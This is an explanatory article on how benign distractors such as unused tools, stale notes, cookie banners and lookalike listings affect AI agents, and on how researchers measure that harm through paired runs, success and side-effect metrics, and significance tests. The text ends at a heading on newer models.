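# Benign distractors that derail AI agents: irrelevant tools, files and page content

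## What is a benign distractor, and where do agents meet one?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. People use agents to write software, fill in forms, search the web and shop. A *benign distractor* is anything an agent sees during this work that the task does not need and that nobody placed there to mislead the agent. Common examples are advertisements and cookie notices on websites, files in a software project that nobody has opened for years, and the extra tools when an agent has fifty but needs only two.

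A language model processes its whole input every time it chooses an action, whereas people deal with most clutter by not looking at it. This section therefore begins with how the model's input is assembled.

### The agent loop

On its own, a language model turns text and images into more text. It cannot open a file or press a button. Ordinary software around the model does that, and the two work in a loop, which Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide from the company that makes the Claude models, sets out in five steps:

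1. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools.
2. The model replies with a structured request to use one or more of them, for example to read a certain file.
3. The application runs the tool.
4. The application sends the model a new input, which contains the original request, the model's reply and the tool's result.
5. The cycle repeats until the model replies with something other than a tool request, usually a final answer.

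So the input only grows. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The first input holds general instructions, the tools, a note on which folder the agent is working in, and the user's message. After each tool call, Codex leaves the earlier input unchanged and adds the call and its result to the end. Engineers call this input the *context*. It is everything the model reads before choosing its next action. An *observation* is the part of the context that reports on the agent's surroundings at one step, such as a screenshot or a tool's output.

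Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the first input has *P* tokens and every step adds *d* more, the model processes *nP* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens over *n* calls, a total that grows with the square of *n*. A distractor of *k* tokens that is in the context from the start accounts for *nk* of them. For example, an unused tool description of 300 tokens accounts for 15,000 tokens over a task of fifty calls. A distractor that arrives in the result of step *j* accounts for (*n* − *j*)*k* tokens, because it stays in the history for all the later calls.

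Providers can cache the unchanged beginning of an input, which lowers the price of processing it again, but Anthropic's *Manage tool context* points out that caching doesn't reduce the number of tokens in the context. A newer option in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* stores the conversation on the provider's server, so the application sends only what is new, but the model still works from the earlier conversation. To reduce what the model rereads at every step, an application has to remove material from the context or keep it out. It can replace a long history with a summary (*compaction*), delete old tool results, or hold back tool descriptions until the model searches for them.

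### A list of tools

A model receives each tool as a piece of text called a *tool definition*, which consists of a name, a description and a list of parameters. The example in Anthropic's *Define tools* is named `get_weather` and has a one-sentence description, a required parameter for the location and an optional one for the temperature unit. Anthropic's system puts all these definitions in the system prompt, at the start of the context, before any instructions from the developer.

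Many tool definitions now reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and services. Someone who runs a calendar, a shop or a database can set up an MCP server that offers tools, and any compatible agent can connect to it. Connecting is easy, so the tools pile up. In Bolin's illustration of Codex, the user asks the agent to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The agent's list includes tools for running commands, planning and searching the web, as well as a weather forecast tool from an MCP server in the user's own settings. Nobody added the weather tool to confuse a coding agent, but it is in the list at every step.

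Tools can also interfere with each other. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends unique tool names within a single server, but two servers may well use the same name. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* examined 1,470 servers and found 32 that each offered a tool called "search". An agent connected to several of those needs software that renames the tools, and it still has to work out which one to use.

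### A code repository

A repository is the folder that holds a software project's code, tests, documentation, settings and usually a good deal of its history. It is often far too large for the context, so a coding agent reads it in pieces. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, does this. A CLAUDE.md file, in which the project's developers write guidance for the agent, goes into the context at the start. The agent has to look for everything else by listing file names, searching for text and opening files that seem relevant.

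Agents rely heavily on names and locations to judge what a file is for. A file called `test_utils.py` in a folder of tests probably has a different purpose from a file of the same name among the core code. If an agent opens the wrong one, that file's contents stay in its context. Agents also keep notes, which the application reloads in later sessions, when the work may have changed.

Standing guidance can become clutter too. Anthropic read records of its staff's use of Claude Code and found individual requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments" (*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026). The two instructions came from different sources, and each presumably made sense to whoever wrote it.

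### A screen or a web page

An agent that uses a website can receive it in three forms, alone or in combination.

A *screenshot* is a picture of the currently visible part of the page. *Page code* is the HTML from which the browser draws the page. The *accessibility tree* is a compact text outline of the page's elements. According to MDN's reference page *Accessibility tree*, browsers derive it from the page code for assistive software such as screen readers. The tree can be much shorter than the code. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) gives the example of a single text box in an online form, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", whose page code runs to more than 100 lines, most of them wrappers and decoration. In the accessibility tree, the same box takes up two entries, one for the heading and one for the box.

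Which distractors an agent meets depends on the form in which it receives the page. Decorative code is clutter only for an agent that reads page code. A link at the foot of the page may be in that code from the first step, while an agent that works from screenshots has to scroll to see it. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) draws this contrast for buttons. An outline of the page can also omit which elements lie on top of others, which a screenshot makes obvious. Vardanyan describes agents that click on elements behind an open dialog box because the outline didn't record the layering.

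Agents also receive new observations as they act. In Playwright, a widely used tool for controlling browsers, most actions automatically return a fresh outline of the page, according to its *Snapshots* documentation. A banner that stays on the page for ten actions can therefore enter the agent's history ten times.

### The definition, and where it strains

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Caution for the Environment*, gave the idea a formal shape for agents that operate screens. At each step *t* the agent faces a state *s*ₜ, which they divide into two parts:

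*s*ₜ = ({*c*ᵤₛₑ}, {*c*_dist})

The first part is content that is useful or necessary for the goal, and the second is content that is irrelevant to the goal and "may suggest another target". Each available action advances the user's goal, follows the distracting content, or does neither. Ma and colleagues also specify that the user and the agent are both benign, and that the environment is risky but not malicious. They built examples in four kinds of scene: pop-up boxes, search results, product recommendations and chat windows.

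Whether content is a distractor depends on the agent's goal. A coupon distracts an agent that has to buy a particular kettle, but it is useful to an agent looking for discounts. A single object can also contain both distracting and useful content. When a pop-up covers the page, the offer inside it is a distraction, but the agent needs the "No thanks" button, and Ma and colleagues count a click on it as a correct action.

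The definition of a benign distractor used here includes both a coupon, which may suggest another target, and a hundred lines of decorative code, which suggest nothing but still fill the context. Whether such inert material does any harm has to be tested by experiment.

"Nobody placed it there" should also be read loosely, because researchers who study clutter usually have to add it themselves. The condition applies to the situation that the clutter represents. *ENVS* (2026) simulates notifications, dialog boxes and a harmless second person who takes notes or looks through folders in other programs on the same computer while the agent works. These interruptions may delay the agent, but they are designed to leave every task solvable.

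A distractor adds something the task does not need, so the definition excludes broken tools and degraded images, which withhold or spoil something the task needs. *MobileBench-OL* (2026) likewise lists advertisement and cookie pop-ups separately from actions that fail to execute. An injection attack differs from a benign distractor because an adversary plants text or images to make the agent follow the adversary's aims instead of the user's.

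### Booking a hotel room

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a double room at the Hotel Aurora in Porto for two nights in March, at no more than €150 a night.

Before the agent opens a page, its context already contains material it may not need. It controls the browser through a set of tools like the one in Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, which gives the model 27 tools by default, including ones for dragging, holding down a key and triple-clicking. A booking might use six or seven. The context also contains the definitions for MCP servers that the user has connected at various times for email, a calendar and a code-hosting site. The calendar is harder to classify than the code-hosting site, because it's unclear at the outset whether the agent will need to check the dates. There is also a file of notes from last year's trip, which includes the line "budget €110 a night".

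The agent opens a booking site and searches. In outline, the page might look like this:

```
dialog "We value your privacy"
  button "Accept all"
  button "Manage choices"
link "Porto tonight from €79. Book now!"
link "Hotel Aurora Ribeira, double room, €134"
link "Hotel Aurora, double room, €142"
link "Gift cards"
```

Only one of the seven lines lists the hotel the user asked for. It comes after a cookie banner, an advertisement and a cheaper hotel with nearly the same name. In a screenshot, the banner might cover the bottom third of the page, possibly hiding the right hotel.

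### Irrelevant, similar, wrong

The items differ in three properties that can vary independently, so calling them all "noise" is not specific enough.

Material is irrelevant if it has no bearing on the task, similar if it resembles the right answer, and wrong if it conflicts with the facts. The code-hosting tools are irrelevant, but they are accurate and look nothing like what the agent is trying to find. The Hotel Aurora Ribeira is a *lookalike distractor*, which papers often call a hard negative. Its listing is truthful, and it would be the right choice for somebody else. The note about a budget of €110 is wrong now, though it was correct last year.

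That note is harder to handle than the other distractors. It concerns the subject of the task, so even an agent that ignored everything irrelevant would read it and might obey it. Nothing in its wording shows that it has expired. Shortening the list of tools or blocking advertisements doesn't help. Someone has to date the note, delete it or check it against what the user said today.

Researchers classify distractors differently, which makes their papers hard to compare. *RealGUINoise* (2026) puts misleading, ambiguous and contradictory content in one category, logical noise, and so groups similar material with wrong material. Another category, visual noise, covers changes to how the interface looks. *No More, No Less* (2026), which studies agents that work through a command line, grades distractors by how close they are to the task. A "blind" distractor contains nothing specific to the task,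 an "informed" one fits the surrounding workspace, and a "targeted" one is highly relevant to the task. On the booking site, an advertisement for kitchen knives would be blind, an offer of travel insurance informed, and another hotel in Porto for the same nights targeted. Findings about blind distractors may not apply to targeted ones.

### What can go wrong

The agent might book the wrong hotel, the Hotel Aurora Ribeira. This is the harm a user is least likely to notice, since the confirmation looks much as expected. In a similar error, the agent might book the right room but also sign the user up for a newsletter.

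The agent might fail to finish because it never dismisses the cookie banner and keeps clicking on an unresponsive page until it runs out of steps, leaving the user without a room.

The agent might also book the right room but take longer to do it. It follows the advertisement, finds that the offer is for tonight only, goes back, searches again and finishes in thirty steps instead of twelve. The user waits longer, and the extra tokens cost money. When Microsoft describes how reasonable tools can hinder one another, it lists longer sequences of actions and higher token costs first, and outright failure only "in some cases". A test that records only whether the agent booked the right room would miss the harm done by the detour.

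## How do researchers measure the harm a distractor does?

The standard method is the *paired run*, in which the agent attempts the same task with and without the distractor while everything else stays the same. Researchers need the comparison because an agent that fails to book a room on a cluttered website might have failed on a clean one too.

### The paired run

For the hotel booking, the researcher keeps the request, starting page, model, tools and step limit the same throughout. She copies the site and adds one thing to the copy, such as a cookie banner. Before running the agent, she checks that the task can still be done, because no agent could complete the booking if the banner hid the only "Book" button and wouldn't close. She runs the agent several times on each version, starting fresh each time, and compares the results task by task.

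Researchers have different ways of checking that their tasks can be solved. *RealGUINoise* had people carry out a sample of its cluttered tasks, and they finished them all within the agents' limit of ten steps. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) asked a model to fix bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, and varied how much of the surrounding code it was given. Each problem comes with tests that decide whether a fix works. He began with 71 problems, ran the known correct fix for each through its tests, and dropped the one problem whose fix failed. He also confirmed that every version of the context contained the lines that the fix has to change.

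That last check matters most in experiments that remove clutter instead of adding it. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that cutting a long context can remove distractors and needed material together, so the change in score combines two opposite effects. An experiment may therefore find that a shorter context lowers the score, even though removing only the distractors would have raised it.

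### When the distractor changes the task

A tool added as a distractor might solve the task. In *ToolMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the steps of worked mathematics solutions into small tools. They gave agents the tools intended for a problem, those tools plus distractors, or distractors alone. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 56.3% of the problems with five distractors and no intended tools, compared with 59.6% with the intended tools alone. It solved some of the distractor-only problems without calling any tool, but when it did call one, it still got 52.1% right. Mathematics problems often have several routes to the answer, and a distractor can provide one.

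If a tool added as a distractor also helps the agent in a robustness test, the measured harm will be too small. A grader that accepts only the intended tool can overstate the harm, because it counts a valid alternative as a failure.

Test designers therefore try to make distractors useless. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) instructs a language model to write tools that fit the user's scenario but can't be used for the goal. If the user is booking a flight, for example, a distractor may concern flights but can't book one. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) starts with tools whose descriptions resemble the right one and keeps only those that cannot run in the current situation. This makes the scoring clean but the test somewhat less realistic, because many wrong tools in ordinary use run without an error message to warn the agent.

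Step limits can also cause an agent that makes no mistakes to fail. If a booking takes nine actions and the limit is ten, two pop-ups that each need a click will put the task over the limit.

### Length, likeness and dose

If an agent succeeds less often after a researcher adds fifty tools, the tools may have distracted it, or the longer context may have caused the drop. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer inputs can lower performance even when they contain little or nothing distracting. So the experiment needs a third version that replaces the fifty tool definitions with neutral filler of the same length.

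*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) uses this control to separate the effect of competing statements from the effect of length. Small language models had to find a statement giving a "secret code", such as the river's, and repeat the code. Liu presented the statement alone, among neutral filler such as random words, or among competing statements of the same form, many of them about other things. With 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time. With the same length of competing statements, it was right 11% to 21% of the time. Most of the damage came from statements that gave the river a different code, which contradict the evidence as well as resemble it. Statements that shared only the format did much less harm.

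Researchers need to handle filler carefully, because a length control can itself lower accuracy. Liu also repeated a method from the 2025 paper that hides the filler from the model but leaves a gap in its place. At 32,000 tokens, the hidden filler lowered accuracy by 46 percentage points, while the same filler left visible did not lower it. Blank space also did damage. On a multiple-choice exam, about 4,000 tokens of it cut the same model's score from 59.1% to 36.0%, whereas neutral text left it at 57.5%. A researcher who used blank space to test the effect of length would have badly overestimated that effect. The results don't show that length is harmless to agents, because the models were small and the main task was artificial lookup.

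Researchers can also separate the effect of distractors from that of context length by keeping the length fixed and raising the share of distracting material. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) did this with one Qwen model and found that performance fell as the share rose.

Researchers can also vary the number of distractors and how closely they resemble the right tool. Choi and colleagues use five levels of similarity, from tools in another branch of mathematics to tools that share keywords with the right one. The registry in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) mixes tools from unrelated fields with near-duplicates such as `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`. It also includes tools that are right for the task but that the agent can't use yet, such as one that updates a calendar event when the agent still has to find out which event to update. If only the near-duplicates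 do harm, better names may help more than a shorter list of tools.

To test how harm varies with the number of distractors, Choi and colleagues add 5, 10, 20 or 50. Each larger set contains the smaller ones, so a change in results between 10 and 20 can't be due to replacing the first ten with harder ones.

### Scoring one action

Ma and colleagues test agents on single screenshots. They call an action *gold* if it serves the user's goal, *distracted* if it follows the distractor, and *invalid* if it matches nothing the agent could do on that screen. If an agent answers with coordinates, they have to fall in the right box. If it answers in words, its description has to overlap enough with the label of a real option.

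All three rates are needed because a model can have a low distraction rate just by failing to produce valid actions. On the pop-up screens, SeeClick, a small model trained to operate interfaces, took the distracted action only 2.2% of the time, against 6.5% for GPT-4o. But 91.2% of SeeClick's actions were invalid and 6.6% were gold, while GPT-4o chose a gold action 86.6% of the time.

A static test like this costs little to run and shows every model the same screen, but it can't show how a mistake affects the rest of the task. Suppose an agent follows a distractor on 5% of screens and a task has twelve screens. If the mistakes are independent and none can be undone, the agent gets through the task without a mistake only 54% of the time (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). If it can press "back" after each mistake, it may finish nearly every task and lose only time.

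Live tests let the agent act and see the consequences, so they show both whether it recovers and how damage builds up. They are harder to control because two attempts may visit different pages, and an agent that opens the wrong page early on may never see the advertisement being tested. Researchers have to record whether the agent encountered the distractor, or they will mistake a run without exposure for resistance.

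### Scoring a whole attempt

The simplest measure is the *success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the goal. A fall in it can be reported in two ways. If success goes from 80% to 70%, the absolute drop is 10 percentage points and the relative drop is 12.5%:

relative drop = (success without clutter − success with clutter) / success without clutter

If an agent's success rate falls from 20% to 10%, the absolute drop is 10 percentage points and the relative drop is 50%. The relative drop is useful for comparing strong and weak agents, but it's easy to inflate by choosing a weak agent. It means little without the two success rates used to calculate it.

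Some studies give the agent several tries. *Pass@3* counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds, which shows whether the agent can do the task at all. It hides unreliability. Suppose every attempt at a task is independent and clutter lowers the chance of success from 90% to 50%:

| Measure | Without clutter | With clutter |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 90% | 50% |
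| At least one of three succeeds (Pass@3) | 99.9% | 87.5% |
| All three succeed | 72.9% | 12.5% |

A fall of 40 points shrinks to about 12 under Pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. The measures also differ widely in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran a coding agent repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of the problems on a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% in all five. A programmer can perhaps run an agent five times and keep the version that passes the tests, but someone booking a hotel can't do the same because the first wrong booking already costs money.

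Success rates can also miss side effects, such as the agent signing up for a newsletter while making a booking. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the state of the software after a task with the state it should be in. Its *misbehaving rate* is the number of unintended changes divided by the number of changes the task required. If a booking should change four entries and the agent also ticks the newsletter box, the rate is 1/4. An attempt counts as correct only if the agent makes every required change and no others.

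Detours leave no such mark, because looking at the wrong page changes nothing. Researchers can count steps and tokens, or compare the whole trajectory with one from a clean run. *RealGUINoise* adapts a formula from speech recognition for this purpose:

trajectory difference = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

This measure is the *edit distance* between the clean run and the cluttered one, divided by *N*, the number of steps in the clean run. The edit distance is the total number of substitutions (*S*), deletions (*D*) and insertions (*I*) that turn the clean run into the cluttered one.

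Suppose an agent books a hotel on a clean site in four steps. It searches, opens the Hotel Aurora, chooses the dates and books. On the cluttered site, one agent closes a banner, searches, opens the Hotel Aurora Ribeira by mistake, goes back, and then completes the other three steps. It has inserted three steps, so its difference is 3/4. Another agent searches and gives up, which deletes three steps and also gives a difference of 3/4. Researchers therefore can't tell from the difference alone whether an agent recovered or failed. In *RealGUINoise*, the agent with the largest average difference had the highest success rate under clutter, and the one with the smallest had the lowest.

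Researchers also need a baseline, because two runs of the same task without the distractor will usually differ somewhat. Only the difference beyond that can be attributed to the distractor.

### Is the drop real?

Here is an invented example. An agent attempts 100 tasks, once with clutter and once without:

| | Succeeds with clutter | Fails with clutter |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without clutter** | 60 | 12 |
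| **Fails without clutter** | 4 | 24 |

Success falls from 72% on the clean version to 64% on the cluttered one. Of the 100 tasks, 84 had the same result in both versions, so they don't show whether clutter helps or hurts. Of the other 16, the agent failed only the cluttered version of 12 and only the clean version of 4.

The exact McNemar test asks how surprising that split would be if clutter made no difference. Each of the 16 tasks would then be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of 4 or fewer on the smaller side's count is

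(1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) / 2¹⁶ = 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.038

where the numbers in brackets are the ways of choosing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 tasks out of 16. A split this lopsided in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the figure, and *p* ≈ 0.077. By the customary threshold of 0.05, the drop isn't statistically significant.

The clutter may still have done harm, because the exact test is conservative. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) shows this by calculating the test's error rates across thousands of scenarios. It recommends a version called mid-*p*, which subtracts the probability of exactly the observed split. Here that probability is 1,820/65,536, or about 0.028, which brings *p* down to 0.049. When the conclusion depends on which reasonable version of the test is used, there are too few data to draw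 one. The researcher should choose the test in advance and, preferably, run more tasks.

Pairing already helps a good deal. If the 72% and 64% had come from two separate sets of 100 tasks, an ordinary comparison would give *p* of about 0.22. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) explains the gain by comparing it to school exams, where a ten-point lead means more if both students took the same exam. On one set of 164 programming problems, he estimates that two typical models must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers.

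### Identical runs that disagree

The invented example leaves out a further problem. Some of those 16 tasks would have changed sides with no clutter involved.

Almost by accident, Sam-Bodden measured how much results vary between identical runs. He ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 70 coding tasks, with identical prompts and the *temperature* set to zero, which is supposed to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. The model solved 25 tasks in the first run and 23 in the second. Six tasks (about 9%) had different outcomes, with four solved only in the first run and two only in the second.

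The score fell from 35.7% to 32.9% between the two runs, a relative drop of 8%. If someone had added a harmless file before the second run, this would have looked like a small distraction effect. The 9% figure, the share of tasks whose result changed, is rough because it comes from one pair of runs (a standard 95% interval is about 4% to 17%). The overall score moved by only about 3 points because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. Still, a reported drop of two or three points on a set this small, from one run of each version, is no evidence of harm.

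Bjarnason and colleagues found the same instability on a larger scale. They ran several coding agents ten times each on all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, and the best and worst runs of the same agent were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero didn't eliminate the instability, because rounding and the way servers group requests can still change a word. In one case, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The two runs then used different search commands, and only one fixed the bug.

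Scores can vary more between runs when the task is long. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that one model scored 0.80 on one attempt at a task and 0.10 on another. Even three attempts per version may be too few. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on a single data-analysis task. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Researchers face the same problem when they compare clean and cluttered versions of one task.

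The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. For a benchmark of 500 problems with typical variation, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 runs of each version, a 2-point difference takes 9 and a 5-point difference takes 2. A 10-point difference shows up in a single run. However, Wang notes that a different set of equally good problems might give a different result, which repeated runs on the original set can't reveal.

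## Do unused tools lower an agent's success?

Unused tools lower success substantially for some models and hardly at all for others, and the number of tools does not reliably predict which will happen.

A longer tool list gives the model more candidates to choose from at every step. It also gives the model more text to read, which adds time and expense even when the choice is easy. The list probably contains more near-duplicates too, since a set of three hundred tools is more likely than a set of ten to include two that search for emails.

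These effects don't always occur together. Suppose the agent that books hotel rooms gets fifty tools for managing source code. It now has fifty more candidates and much more text, but no new near-duplicates, because a tool for merging code changes looks nothing like one for reserving a room. Connecting a second travel site instead may add only four tools, all of which look right. Longer definitions for the existing tools would add text but no candidates. Most experiments change two or three of these factors at once, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

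### Three hundred tools at once

ComplexMCP comes closest to a direct test. Li and colleagues built it around seven simulated applications, including a messaging service, a shop and a flight-booking site. The applications provide about half of its 315 tools, and many of these depend on one another. To send a message, for example, an agent may first have to look up the recipient's identifier and lift a block. The other tools, such as unit converters, work on their own. The instructions for the 47 tasks never name the tools required, and the hardest task takes more than thirty different tools and over sixty calls.

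Li and colleagues tested four models while raising the number of distractor tools from zero to the full set. The performance of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 dropped markedly once the list passed 300 tools. The newer models, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4, largely maintained their performance.

With the full list, Gemini 3 Flash completed 55.3% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 41.8%, DeepSeek-V3 19.9% and GPT-4o 14.9%. Three human volunteers, who called the same tools by typing commands, averaged 93.6%. These scores do not measure distraction. Claude Opus 4 failed more than half of the tasks even though the extra tools hardly affected it. GPT-5.1 completed 19.1%, which Li and colleagues attribute to its tendency to give up politely after errors it could have recovered from.

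The success rates are imprecise because they come from only 47 tasks, each worth 2.1 percentage points. Gemini 3 Flash's 55.3% is 26 tasks out of 47, and a standard 95% interval around it runs from about 41% to 69%. Each model's three runs gave very similar success rates, but that only means the result is stable on these particular tasks.

A paired comparison between a short list and a long one is more sensitive. But with one run of each version, even if no task goes the other way, the agent would have to fail at least six tasks only with the distractors, a drop of almost 13 points, for an exact McNemar test to reach significance (*p* ≈ 0.03). A set of this size can therefore detect a large drop, but it can't distinguish a model that ignores 300 extra tools from one that fails two or three tasks because of them.

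The extra text costs money in either case. ComplexMCP's tool definitions take up nearly 30,000 tokens. A typical attempt by Gemini 3 Flash involves about twelve calls to the model, each of which includes the definitions, so they account for about 360,000 tokens. In the same attempt, the model writes about 900 tokens and the tools return about 1,750.

### Choosing a tool and finishing a task

In a different kind of test, adding unused tools did lower accuracy. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used ToolBench, a public collection of tools and matching requests. Qwen3.6-Plus was shown every tool in a pool and had to pick one for each request. It picked the target tool 92.4% of the time from a pool of 15 and 78.2% of the time from a pool of 640, a relative drop of 15%.

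This is compatible with the ComplexMCP result because choosing a tool and finishing a task are different tests. A selection test, like a test on single screenshots, stops after one action. In a real task, a hotel agent that calls a flight search by mistake gets back a list of flights and can try again, having wasted one step. Selection accuracy can therefore fall by more than the share of tasks finished.

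It can also understate the loss when mistakes add up. If a task takes six independent choices and the agent can't undo any of them, it would finish 62% of its tasks at 92.4% accuracy per choice and 23% at 78.2%.

When the tool list is long, some errors are failures to call any tool. In another measurement, Li, Song and colleagues found that the share of requests where the model called no tool rose from 8% to 19% as the list grew. Renaming similar tools probably wouldn't prevent these failures, which overall accuracy doesn't separate from cases where the model confuses one tool with another.

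The same team measured the effect of the amount of text in tool definitions. Most of its members work at Alibaba Cloud, whose tools for managing virtual networks have very long definitions. For two Qwen models, 120 of these tools take up more than 166,000 tokens, or about 1,400 each. ComplexMCP's tools average about 95 tokens each, so the 120 network tools take up more than five times as much text as 315 ComplexMCP tools. With the 120 network tools loaded, Qwen3-Max needed over 100 seconds to choose a tool and fill in its parameters, and with 180 it needed over 200. The team built a gateway that shortens tool lists, so it has an interest in showing that long ones cause problems. But a wait of three minutes per step would be a good reason to shorten a list even if accuracy didn't change.

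### Similar tools and longer tasks

Intuitively, similar tools should do more harm than unrelated ones. A model usually sees only a tool's definition, not its code. On a probability problem, it can easily rule out a tool that computes the area of a triangle. Choosing between two tools that solve linear equations is harder if they differ only in the input format they expect.

Similar tools should do more harm in longer tasks, because a wrong number from an early step carries into all the later ones. If they lower the chance of a correct step from 99% to 97%, success falls from 97% to 91% on a three-step task and from 82% to 54% on a twenty-step task, assuming no mistake can be repaired.

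ToolMATH lets researchers check both expectations, since Choi and colleagues vary similarity, number of distractors and length of task separately. Their five levels of similarity are:

1. random tools from other branches of mathematics;
2. random tools from the whole collection;
3. random tools from the same branch as the problem;
4. the tools closest in meaning to the intended ones, according to a program that compares their names and descriptions;
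5. the tools that share the most keywords with the intended ones, with closeness of meaning as the tie-breaker.

They measure length by counting the steps that depend on earlier steps. They conclude that accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, and that similar distractors add to the fall, mostly in the longest problems. Their detailed results support the point about length much better than the point about similarity. These are the accuracies of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, by number of dependent steps:

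| Tools shown | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tools only | 88% | 82% | 83% | 72% | 60% | 33% |
| Plus 50 distractors, level 1 | 90% | 86% | 85% | 68% | 57% | 33% |
| Plus 5 distractors, level 5 | 91% | 81% | 78% | 65% | 62% | 27% |
| Plus 50 distractors, level 5 | 88% | 82% | 85% | 68% | 59% | 40% |

Accuracy falls by more than half from left to right but changes by only a few points in either direction from top to bottom, and fifty lookalikes did no more harm than five. The right-hand column also seems to rest on only about 15 problems, since its values change in increments of about one fifteenth. The difference between 33% and 40% would then be a single problem. For problems with eight or more steps, accuracies change in increments of one seventh. Many more long problems would be needed to show that similarity matters most in the longest ones, if it does.

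Choi and colleagues also took the problems that each model solved with only the intended tools and report what share it still solved after they added distractors. For Qwen2.5-7B, this share fell from 94.3% with unrelated tools (level 1) to 86.9% with lookalikes (level 5). For GPT-4o-mini, it stayed at about 90% at every level. For Llama 3 8B, it was 66.1% at level 1 and 73.0% at level 5, so the lookalikes did less damage than the unrelated tools.

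With five level-3 distractors, Qwen2.5-7B failed nearly a tenth of the problems it had solved without them. The distractors didn't cause all of these failures, because a second run without distractors would also have failed some of those problems. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the distractors (60.6%) than without them (59.6%), because the model also solved problems it had previously failed.

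The stronger models' accuracy barely changed. With five level-3 distractors, Claude 4.6 went from 98.4% to 97.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 99.2% to 99.0%, and GPT-5 stayed at 99.2%. The results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are limited evidence of resistance, because GPT-5 called a tool on only 5% of the problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 19%. They mostly did the mathematics themselves, so they rarely had to choose between tools. Claude 4.6 is a better test because it called tools on about two-thirds of the problems. On problems where it used tools, its accuracy was 97.9% without distractors and 96.5% with them.

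*Beyond Static Tools* (Lu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a study of scientific problems, comes closer to separating the effect of more candidate tools from the effect of a longer prompt. Its library of small scientific functions grew from 100 to 500, but the prompt stayed short because the model saw only a few functions retrieved by a search. The study tested three older models on four subjects with two search methods, giving 24 comparisons. Accuracy was lower with 500 functions than with 100 in 18 of them and higher in 6, often by only a few points. The largest drop was for Qwen2.5-7B on materials science, from 35.8% to 24.0%. Lu and colleagues suggest that similar functions crowd the right one out of the search results and also confuse the model when the right one is retrieved. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, and if the first is correct, the search causes most of the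 drop.

### Overlap in ordinary use

In ordinary use, distractors accumulate as people connect MCP servers; nobody selects them by level of similarity. Microsoft uses the term *tool-space interference* for cases where tools or agents that are reasonable on their own make each other less effective when they are present together. In its example, a team of agents has to do something on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The team could use the website, terminal commands or GitHub's own MCP server, and each of these works. But if one agent switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the terminal stays on the old version, and the next agent may edit the wrong files. A tool-selection test would miss this problem because it comes from mixing suitable tools, not from picking a wrong one.

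Most of the 1,470 servers that Microsoft examined have four tools or fewer, but the largest has 256 and the next ten have more than 100 each. GitHub's server had 91 and Playwright's had 29. A user can therefore get a long list of tools by connecting either one large server or many small ones. Connecting many small servers seems more likely to produce overlapping tools, because their developers don't consult one another.

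The survey found 775 tools whose names collided with another tool's. In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk on the same survey, Easterbrook and Payne explain that model providers reject a request that contains two tools with the same name, so exact collisions should rarely confuse a model. Names that only overlap cause no error. An agent could easily have `web_search`, `search_web`, `google_search` and `brave_web_search`, which are among the survey's examples.

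Whether that matters depends on what the tools do. If all four return similar results, the agent can use any of them, and Microsoft accepts that such redundancy may be harmless. Problems are more likely when tools with similar names have different effects. For tasks that require changing an existing calendar event, the distractors in *ToolChoiceConfusion* include a tool that creates a new one. An agent that picks it gets no error message, and its user ends up with two appointments.

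Microsoft counted conditions that could cause interference but didn't measure how often agents fail because of them. Its survey is therefore evidence that users are exposed to overlapping tools, but it doesn't establish that the overlap does them much harm.

### Newer models

Two studies from mid-2026 include more recent models, and in both the models spent effort on tools they didn't need.

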